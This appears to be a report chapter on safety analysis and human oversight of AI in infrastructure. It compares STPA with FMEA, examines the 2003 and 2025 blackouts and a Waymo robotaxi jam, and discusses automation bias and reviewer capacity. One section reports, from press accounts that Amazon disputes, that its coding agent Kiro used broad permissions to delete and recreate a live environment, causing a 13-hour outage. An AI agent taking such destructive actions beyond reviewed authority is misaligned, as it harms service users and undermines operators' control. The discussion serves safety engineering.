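In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part could fail and trace the effects upwards. They usually also score each failure for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply the scores to set priorities. They would quickly find the jammed reactor switch, the dead sensor and the crashed server. They could miss the refused advice, because nothing in that scenario is broken, although someone applying FMEA to the software might well list "no advice given" as a failure.

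STPA includes no probabilities. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defends this by defining risk as how well a system's controls can enforce its constraints, rather than how likely failures are. Software does not wear out or break at random, so a failure rate for a mistaken requirement means little. This argument is persuasive for the missing switch measurement, which is either in the design or not. It is less helpful to a manager who can afford a second operator or a second data link, but not both. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but in a power grid many of them lead to the same blackout.

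Machine learning also weakens Leveson's argument a little, because a company can measure how often the AI's past forecasts were wrong and put that rate into a fault tree. The rate will be reasonable for ordinary nights but may be badly wrong for conditions not covered by the model's data.

### What the comparisons found

Leveson and Thomas write that, in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent studies support a weaker claim.

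For *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, FMEA and fault trees. The students worked in three groups of seven on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, with two hours per task.

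| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36 percent more requirements than FMEA but took about 23 percent longer, so its advantage was real but modest. STPA was the slowest of the three methods for beginners, and the two-hour limit may have cut the STPA groups short. The experiment could not show how many hazards all three methods missed, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared each method with the total the students reported, not with a list of known hazards.

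A second comparison directly contradicts the handbook. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system. Both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found another 9, and FMEA alone found another 8. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, but neither method found a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the system needed little human input. One person carried out each analysis, so some differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

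The most favourable evidence comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored an evaluation in which experts from five bodies, including its European and Brazilian counterparts and NASA, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. The organisers withheld the problems that had emerged in service until the experts had finished. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that the experts found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. Most of the experts also believed that STPA would have caught the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

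Withholding the known problems strengthened the evaluation, and practising regulators are better judges than students. But the test systems had problems that the standard process had missed, which favours any new method. The conclusion about the 737 MAX also rests on opinion after the event, and the lead author, John Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook. The evaluation is good evidence that STPA can find problems other methods miss, but it gives no reason to drop those methods.

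Nuclear engineers came to a similar view in work for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. Their presentation, recorded by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, compared the strengths of several methods for analysing digital control systems, including STPA and two forms of FMEA. The presenters said no single method was sufficient and engineers had to combine them. For the voltage example, engineers could reasonably use STPA first to find the scenario of the refused advice, then a fault tree to estimate how much a direct alarm reduces the danger.

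Results also depend heavily on who does the analysis. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found the same weakness in a related method. Individuals performed poorly with it, but the results improved significantly when the researchers pooled everyone's analyses. This suggests giving the voltage study to several people who know different parts of the job, including at least one who works nights.

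In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested AcciMap, AcciNet and the STAMP method for accident investigation. They concluded that such methods need more research before users can rely on them with confidence. A separate study by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, found no meaningful difference among the three in how consistently analysts repeated their own results. An operator therefore has little scientific reason to choose one over another, and might as well use the one its staff already know.

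### Learned models, and changes after the analysis

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to machine learning, mostly outside infrastructure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard, much like the Mars lander's software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that many hazards arise in the surrounding system, where analysts can study them without first understanding how the model works internally. This could help grid companies, which often buy models they cannot inspect.

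STPA is harder to apply when a learned model is itself the controller. In conventional systems, its steps correspond clearly to parts that somebody designed, but a trained neural network has no written control algorithm for the analyst to read. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a control policy by trial and error. The voltage adviser is an easier case because a person operates the switches, but analysts still cannot look up the rule that determines when it gives no advice.

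Models that change after the analysis are a more practical problem. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times, which is demanding. A company may analyse the voltage adviser in January, receive a retrained version in March and lose a large power station in June. Its control diagram will look the same throughout, although the forecasts and the speed at which voltage can rise may have changed.

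Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change, planned or unplanned. She proposes recording the assumptions behind a safety analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. For the voltage adviser, the assumptions would include the six-minute response, the maximum rate of voltage rise and the power stations available at night. The company can monitor all three from exercise records and grid data, which would also reveal Rasmussen's drift before it led to an accident.

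Repeating the whole analysis after every update would take too much work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. The analysis was worth the effort, but it took too long to repeat every month. With conventional software, engineers can often tell from the changed code which assumptions to recheck. But retraining can alter a model's behaviour anywhere, so the company has to test the new version's behaviour before it reaches the control room. For example, it could replay the nights on which voltage rose fastest, with some of the AI's advice refused.

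## What failures show: four cases tested strand by strand

We can make a hypothetical voltage adviser fail however we like, so real failures are a harder test of whether technical architecture, governance and human factors should be considered together. For each failure, we ask what went wrong in each strand, which faults mattered only in combination, and whether a fix in one strand would have been enough.

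The best-documented cases are two blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. AI caused neither, but both are useful because they involved the kind of control room where utilities now want to put AI, and because investigators spent months on the data. AI was involved in two smaller incidents in December 2025, a jam of robotaxis in San Francisco and an outage at Amazon's cloud business. Most of the public evidence on those two comes from the companies or from people in dispute with them.

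### Ohio, August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the lines and the regional body MISO oversaw reliability. Just before 15:05, the grid there could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. An hour later it was collapsing, and for most of that hour the people in charge did not know anything was wrong.

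| Time | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's main analysis program stops giving usable results | MISO's technical staff, on and off |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls | Apparently nobody |
| 14:41–14:54 | The server running the alarms fails, then its backup | FirstEnergy's IT staff |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects | Neither FirstEnergy's operators nor MISO |
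| 15:32 | Another line touches a tree and disconnects | A tree-trimming crew, which later reported the wrong line |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same | AEP, the neighbouring utility |
| 16:06 | A fourth line disconnects under overload, and the blackout spreads beyond Ohio | Too late for anyone to stop it |

FirstEnergy had a backup server, but when the main server failed, the software moved the stalled alarm program across, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This is an almost pure case of common-cause failure. Correct measurements kept arriving from the grid, and neighbouring organisations received them too, but nothing turned them into alarms on FirstEnergy's screens. Engineers can set up an alarm system to warn of its own failure, but nobody at FirstEnergy had done so.

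MISO should have been able to warn the company. It had a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to work out the flow on every line. Just after noon the program produced a bad result. An analyst turned off its automatic trigger, fixed the data error behind the problem, forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. Colleagues later noticed, but the program failed again because its model still included a line in southern Ohio that had since disconnected. A MISO operator wrongly insisted that the line was in service, and nobody rang the neighbouring control room to check until about 15:30.

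FirstEnergy's control room received plenty of hints. AEP called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a shared line that had tripped, and both times FirstEnergy said it had seen nothing at its end. A nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes. The operators rarely told one another about such calls, and it was 15:42 before one of them told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." One operator worked across the hall from the rest, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they had no simulator training for emergencies.

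The IT staff had known about the server failures for an hour, because each one had paged them automatically. They restarted the main server by 15:08, their diagnostics showed every process running, and they considered the job done. No alarms were reaching the control room, but no procedure required the IT staff to check with the operators there.

Authority was just as unclear. MISO was responsible for reliability in FirstEnergy's area, but FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO the power to direct it. The task force thinks MISO should have issued orders anyway, but MISO knew too little to issue any.

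Few of these faults would have mattered alone. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before without a blackout. The outage of the southern Ohio line had no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, and mattered only because it kept MISO's state estimator from working. But the alarms and the state estimator were both down from 14:14 until 15:41, so both organisations missed the loss of the first line. The gap between IT and operations is also good evidence for the shared analysis that the moderate version of integration requires. The IT staff repaired a server, but nobody was responsible for connecting that work to the operators' need for alarms.

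Even so, trimming the trees would probably have been enough. The three lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings when they failed, so they should have stayed in service if the ground beneath them had been clear. Trimming is physically simple, but somebody has to require it, and no national standard for tree clearance existed. FirstEnergy's five-year cutting cycle was normal for the industry.

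Working alarms are a less certain remedy. Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after losing a line, and the second line failed 26 minutes after the first. The operators would still have had until 16:06 to prevent the wider collapse. According to the task force's modelling, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 22 percent of what the area was using, would have been enough. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for this, so an operator who had never rehearsed an emergency would have had to decide to black out those customers, and might well have hesitated.

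So a repair in one strand could have prevented this blackout. But the control room's alarms could still have failed without operators noticing, and the next disturbance might have involved something other than a tree.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and some regions of Spain did not get it back for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The blackout had no single root cause, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind because it involved excessively high voltage.

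The physics explains why nobody could intervene. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work. A surplus raises the voltage, so reactors or generators have to absorb it. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. For example, a plant producing 100 megawatts might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If its output fell to 50 megawatts, it would absorb only 10 units, and the other 10 would push the voltage up. A plant with active voltage control would absorb more as the voltage rose.

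Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* details the panel's sequence of events. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung rhythmically. Operators in Spain and France responded with agreed measures, such as reducing exports and reconnecting lines. The oscillations died down, but the lines now carried less power, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when the swings lowered the voltage, and had to reconnect them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32.

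Then output from large renewable plants fell by about 500 megawatts within a minute, and voltage climbed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 megawatts, and in the two seconds after that it lost 928 more. Each loss pushed the voltage higher for the plants still connected. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer did.

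Automatic emergency schemes worked as designed but did not help. When frequency falls, usually because there is too little generation, they disconnect customers. This does not lower an excessive voltage and may raise it further. The failure resembles Leveson's account of accidents in which no part breaks, although some parts of the Spanish system did fall short. Several generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some large conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to.

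Governance explains much of this. Elsewhere in Europe, the upper voltage limit on the main grid was 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed 435 on occasion, the same level at which some generators were free to disconnect. Conventional power stations faced no penalty for poor voltage support. EPRI (2025), the American power industry's research institute, noted that Spain had for years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the Spanish grid operator had already identified this shortfall and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the requirements.

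On human factors, no training would have let an operator save the grid in the last 27 seconds. Operators could have reconnected more reactors in the ten minutes between the end of the oscillations and the final voltage rise. But the voltage was within limits then, and reconnecting reactors too early could have brought back the low voltages they had just dealt with. The fault was in giving people a task that could suddenly become too fast for them. The panel therefore recommends switching reactors automatically, which conventional control equipment can do without AI.

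The damping measures, the manual reactors and the fixed settings at renewable plants did their damage in combination, but the panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the grid in step with the rest of Europe. Using the voltage control that many plants already had would therefore probably have been enough to prevent the cascade.

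This repair is hard to classify as technical or governance, since engineers had to change the settings and a regulator had to approve the change. The case also exposes a weakness in the moderate version of integration. According to UKERC, the grid operator had already done the relevant analysis and shared it with the regulator. There was still no timely decision, and more shared analysis would not have produced one. The panel wants regulators to monitor compliance and use penalties, but its recommendations are voluntary.

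### San Francisco, December 2025

In the case of the robotaxi company Waymo, AI did the work and people checked it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

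Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops. Not all of them involved dark signals, since ordinary traffic can also hold a car for two minutes. The company says that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests began to far exceed the usual number, and that it suspended service at about 5:55.

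The city's records suggest that the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written also for the fire, police and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car that was in the way. A stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had officially stopped.

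Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The power cut therefore created a common-cause failure among people, because the same surge that left cars standing in the street also tied up the phone line for getting them moved.

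A car that is unsure of a junction should not guess, and a human check is a sensible precaution for a new service. Waymo said it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The fleet then grew, but nobody adjusted the rule to what the remote staff could handle if hundreds of cars met dark signals at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo said it was now adapting the checks to its current scale.

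The cars' behaviour while waiting for staff to answer also mattered. A car that pulled over after a minute without an answer would have blocked far less traffic, however long the queue. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that simply stops in a live lane, as a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve its classification as highly automated. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats every car separately. Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would explain. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is right without figures for the requests and the staff on duty.

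Suspending service hours earlier would probably have helped, since cars were still blocking streets long after 5:55. Waymo instead added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. This is cheap and would probably have prevented much of the jam. But it works partly by removing a human check, so the cars have to handle dark junctions well enough without it. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is some reassurance, but those cars could still ask for confirmation.

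The repair is also specific to power cuts. It reduces requests at dark signals, but does little for a car that faces a collapsed bridge and has no connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that this outage had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and raised the possible effects of hundreds of stationary robotaxis after an earthquake.

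The regulatory response has centred on the utilities commission, which questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo admitted there to a "small number" of cases in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later the company told the commission that the event raised no safety issue requiring action in the commission's current rulemaking. San Francisco disagreed, and in February it asked the commission and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with local agencies. Waymo's repair changes the technology, while the city's proposal would prepare for future failures whose causes are not yet known.

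### Amazon's coding agent, December 2025

AI agents that can change live systems raise a more direct question about limits. In mid-December 2025, a tool run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem by itself and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent reportedly had the same permissions as an operator, and no second person had to review its changes.

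Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI, in a statement that appears in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It says the interruption affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take.

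Both accounts are compatible with an agent that had too much access and used it badly, but they differ over which of these to call the cause. Amazon called the agent's involvement a coincidence because a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made it, but pointed out that this time an agent did. The details remain uncertain because Amazon has not published its internal review. Losing a spending tool is also much less serious than losing a water supply.

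If the reporting is accurate, the technical fault was the agent's broad access, the governance fault was the lack of mandatory review, and the human-factors fault was letting the agent work unattended. The outage would not have happened without all three, so fixing any one might have prevented it. Narrower permissions, for example, would have stopped the deletion even with careless engineers and no mandatory review. Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that each department should simply do its own job well.

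AWS reportedly made peer review mandatory afterwards. That is sensible for a few risky changes a week, but if agents start proposing hundreds a day, the reviewers could face a backlog, as Waymo's remote staff did on 20 December. AWS would then have to set the number of reviewers, the agents' permissions and the review rule together.

### Hindsight, selection and where to stop

Anyone who knows how an accident ended can pick out the warnings that mattered. AEP's calls stand out in FirstEnergy's phone transcripts because we now know AEP was right. To the operators, they were a few calls among many on a day that everyone interviewed described as reasonably typical, and they conflicted with a screen that showed no trouble. Hindsight may also distort the Spanish case by making the ten minutes before the final rise look like a missed opportunity.

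One partial protection is to count only what people could have known beforehand. FirstEnergy's staff knew that the alarms had failed before. San Francisco's filing describes an afternoon in June 2025 when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. These were real warnings, but companies also receive warnings about problems that never lead to a failure, and nobody collects those in a report.

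Selection is a more serious problem. All four cases show weaknesses in at least two strands, but this doesn't establish that such weaknesses cause disasters, because they may be common among all operators. If nine in ten infrastructure operators had them at any time, four operators picked at random would all have them about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), even if the weaknesses had never done any harm. FirstEnergy's tree-cutting was within common industry practice, so many utilities presumably had similar trees and no blackout.

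Comparing failures with similar occasions that went well would be more informative. The Waymo case comes close to allowing this, because the company says the same confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages. This suggests that what changed was the number of simultaneous requests, and it is better evidence than the jam alone.

People who ask any of the three questions also tend to find a failure of the kind they ask about. In governance, for example, a manager or regulator could nearly always have done more. How much they find depends on where they stop looking. The 2003 task force linked the word "cause" to the organisations responsible for preparing for trouble. It therefore ruled that poor management of reactive power was a cause of the blackout, but that the shortage of reactive power itself was not. ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to assign responsibility, and it listed physical conditions,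 equipment settings and rules side by side in one diagram. Under the task force's rule, the Iberian blackout would look much more like a failure of governance. Amazon traced its outage no further than the access settings, and so classed it as user error.

Missing data limit even the best investigations. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes the panel's warnings that some generators had no fault records and that poorly synchronised clocks left the exact order of some events uncertain. San Francisco says its count of incidents is too low because staff were busy with the emergency. Evidence about human factors probably suffers most from such gaps, since equipment often records its own state but people seldom write down what they believed at the time.

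Some of the repairs were cheap, which is the hardest fact for supporters of integration to explain. FirstEnergy could have cut a few trees, and a simple check could have alerted its operators that the alarms had stopped working. Spain could have used voltage controls that many plants already had, and AWS could have given its agent fewer permissions. None of these repairs needs a single owner for all three strands. Normal accident theory, which holds that complex and tightly connected systems will sooner or later fail in combinations nobody foresaw, suggests that some other failure would have followed eventually. Even if it had, delaying a blackout that affected 50 million people by some years would have been well worth the cost of cutting the trees.

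It is less clear that anyone could have identified these repairs in advance. If FirstEnergy's engineers had listed 200 equally plausible repairs in early 2003, at $50,000 each, doing them all would have cost $10 million. Estimates of the blackout's cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The repairs would clearly have been worthwhile for society, but FirstEnergy would have paid for all of them, while most of the losses fell on people and businesses elsewhere. Someone outside the company therefore had to require the work, but the industry's reliability standards were voluntary in 2003. The task force's most important recommendation was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations.

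## Human oversight and the limits of what operators can do

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this is much harder to inspect than a physical requirement such as trimming trees near power lines. A utility may assign someone to oversee an AI component who is unable to catch its mistakes. It is therefore more useful to treat oversight as a capacity that someone has to design, build and test than as a position to fill.

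*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for human oversight. Three concern monitoring: signs of trouble must reach the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. The other two concern intervention: the overseer must have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and some available action must work in the circumstances. If, for example, each condition held in nine out of ten emergencies, independently of the others, an auditor who checked only one would probably be satisfied, but all five would hold in only 59 percent of emergencies (0.9⁵).

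### The ironies of automation

The difficulty of human oversight predates machine learning. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes designers who think operators are unreliable and so automate as much of their work as possible. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not automate, which may be an arbitrary mix that nobody has planned how to support. Mostly, they have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

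Operators who only monitor an automated process lose the skills they need to control it themselves. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

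Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build one. An operator who has to take over immediately must act without that picture.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but somebody still has to notice if it fails. In 2003, the alarm in FirstEnergy's control room failed and nobody there noticed. Making operators log the readings by hand does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

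The most serious irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For a person to check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient, as when a model issues twelve recommendations an hour with reasons.

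Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Automation should also fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide the fault until it is too late to control. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. Because reliable automation gives operators little practice, the most successful systems may require the most spending on operator training, even though they cause the least trouble.

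### Four different human problems

Suppose the AI voltage adviser wrongly recommends disconnecting a reactor while voltage is rising, which would push the voltage higher. At least four problems could keep the operator from dealing with this in time:

- **Automation bias:** The operator sees a reading of 424 kilovolts, above the permitted band, but trusts the advice over the reading and disconnects the reactor.
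- **Complacency:** The advice has been right for months, so the operator accepts it without looking at the reading.
- **Loss of situation awareness:** The operator looks at the reading but does not know that a power station disconnected an hour ago, and so cannot tell where the voltage is heading.
- **Deskilling:** The operator rejects the advice, but is out of practice at controlling voltage by hand and takes eleven minutes over a job that used to take six.

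Writers often conflate skill loss, complacency, automation bias and loss of situation awareness, although these problems need different remedies. The medical editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, for example, uses "automation bias" for over-reliance on AI in general. Simulator practice should help an operator who has become slow, but it will not make a complacent operator look at the screen. An alarm triggered directly by the voltage measurement might get that operator's attention. Displaying the evidence against each option may reduce automation bias, while an operator who has lost track of the grid needs a briefing and some time.

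### Four oversight modes, at two speeds

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four ways of dividing decisions between people and AI in infrastructure. The table applies each to a fast event, the last 27 seconds of the Iberian blackout, and to a slow, hypothetical one. In the slow event, a water main bursts at night, the town's reservoir will be empty in six hours, and an AI component schedules the pumps.

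| Mode | What people do | Voltage collapse (27 seconds) | Burst main (six hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation; the AI acts within preset safety limits | Fast enough, if engineers planned for this kind of event | The AI may mistake the leak for demand and pump more water into it |
| On the loop | Supervise, and interrupt or take over if necessary | No time to understand the event, let alone override the AI | Works if something alerts the supervisor |
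| In the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Waiting for approval blocks the only response that is fast enough | Works if the operator can check each change properly |
| In command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Helps only through limits and reserves set beforehand | Works well, for example by putting the hospital ahead of factories |

Sharma and Pursiainen similarly recommend full automation for tasks such as balancing loads within milliseconds, on-the-loop supervision for steady operation and predictive maintenance, in-the-loop approval for restoring service, and human command for crises. Bainbridge is stricter about failures that develop within seconds. She argues that they require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that a process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

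On-the-loop supervision is weaker than it looks. Sharma and Pursiainen describe the supervisor's role as passive and recommend it for stable conditions, but people's attention fails after half an hour in those conditions. In practice, an alarm monitors the system and a person responds to it. They also expect systems to switch between modes as needed. Operators take time to move from monitoring to controlling, so a switch in the middle of an emergency would delay their response when they have the least time to spare.

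Their paper is conceptual and reports no trials. A company can use it to make a reasonable first guess at a mode for each task, but then has to test that guess with its own staff. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for such testing, along with exercises and simulator training, and warn that a stream of AI alerts can overwhelm the people meant to supervise.

### When requests outrun reviewers

Suppose 20 people review requests from an AI system, and each request takes one person two minutes. Their oversight capacity, the number of AI decisions they can properly review in a given time, is 10 a minute. On an ordinary day four requests arrive each minute, so the reviewers are busy 40 percent of the time. A manager looking for savings might think the team is too big.

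Then a power cut raises the rate to 15 a minute. The backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 150 after half an hour. At 10 a minute the team needs 15 minutes to clear 150 requests, so a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer. In general, if a requests arrive each minute and the team can clear c, then after t minutes of overload

backlog = (a − c) × t

wait = backlog ÷ c

If the rate then falls back to four a minute, the team clears six a minute from the backlog and needs another 25 minutes to finish, so a half-hour surge disrupts the service for 55 minutes. A trial on an ordinary day would not have revealed the backlog or the delay. Waymo's backlog in San Francisco arose in much the same way.

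To keep up with 15 requests a minute, the company would need 30 reviewers, or the existing 20 would have to review each request in 80 seconds. Hurrying is more dangerous because the manager may see a short queue even if reviewers are approving requests they have not properly checked. Engineers could instead group requests with the same cause so that reviewers can answer them together, or choose a safer action for the AI to take while it waits.

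### Why most alarms can be false

A model can be very accurate and still give operators mostly false alarms. Suppose one sensor reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault, and the model detects 99 percent of faults but raises an alarm on 1 percent of healthy readings. Out of 100,000 readings, 100 come from faults, and the model flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy readings. Only about 9 percent of the 1,098 alarms operators receive are real.

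An operator who has learned that ten alarms in eleven are false has fairly good reason to doubt the next one, though this will sometimes mean dismissing a real fault. Cutting false alarms from 1 percent of healthy readings to 0.1 percent would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 9 percent to about half. Telling operators to take every alarm seriously would not change that share, and even a model that caught every fault would leave it at about 9 percent if the false alarm rate stayed at 1 percent.

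Adding a second model with the same accuracy could work even better. If operators heard only the alarms on which both models agreed, about 91 percent would be real, but one more fault in every 100 would be missed. This requires the two models to make their mistakes independently, which they will not do if they share a faulty sensor.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If the original model checks 1,000 readings a minute, it raises about 11 alarms a minute, slightly more than the 20 reviewers can clear. The backlog would grow all day, mostly because of false alarms.

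Rare errors in advice cause the opposite problem. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an operator checks twelve an hour, the operator will see a wrong one about every 83 hours, or once in ten shifts, but must read the other 999 just as carefully. Complacency is an understandable response to this work, and warning operators to stay alert is unlikely to prevent it.

### Experiments with AI advice

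Few experiments have tested AI advice under control-room conditions. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87. One group worked with ordinary alarms and a second with alarms sorted by priority. A third had the sorted alarms and procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus an AI adviser that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed recovery steps.

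Every group faced three faults. Two were fairly simple failures in a tank's pressure control and nitrogen supply. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating.

With the simpler faults, the group with AI advice reacted and recovered significantly faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the alarm flood, the advice made no significant difference to errors or outcomes, and its only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms. Sorting the alarms by priority, a much simpler aid, did significantly reduce errors in the flood (p = 0.034).

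This is suggestive, but with just over 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. Amazu and colleagues also made about 30 comparisons between the first two groups, so one or two would probably have been significant by chance. Experienced operators might behave differently from students. A company should at least test its AI adviser in an alarm flood before relying on it there, since good results with simple faults may not carry over.

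*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that studies often use lay people or online crowd workers as participants, which is a common weakness in this field. About a third of the studies it covers only simulated the AI.

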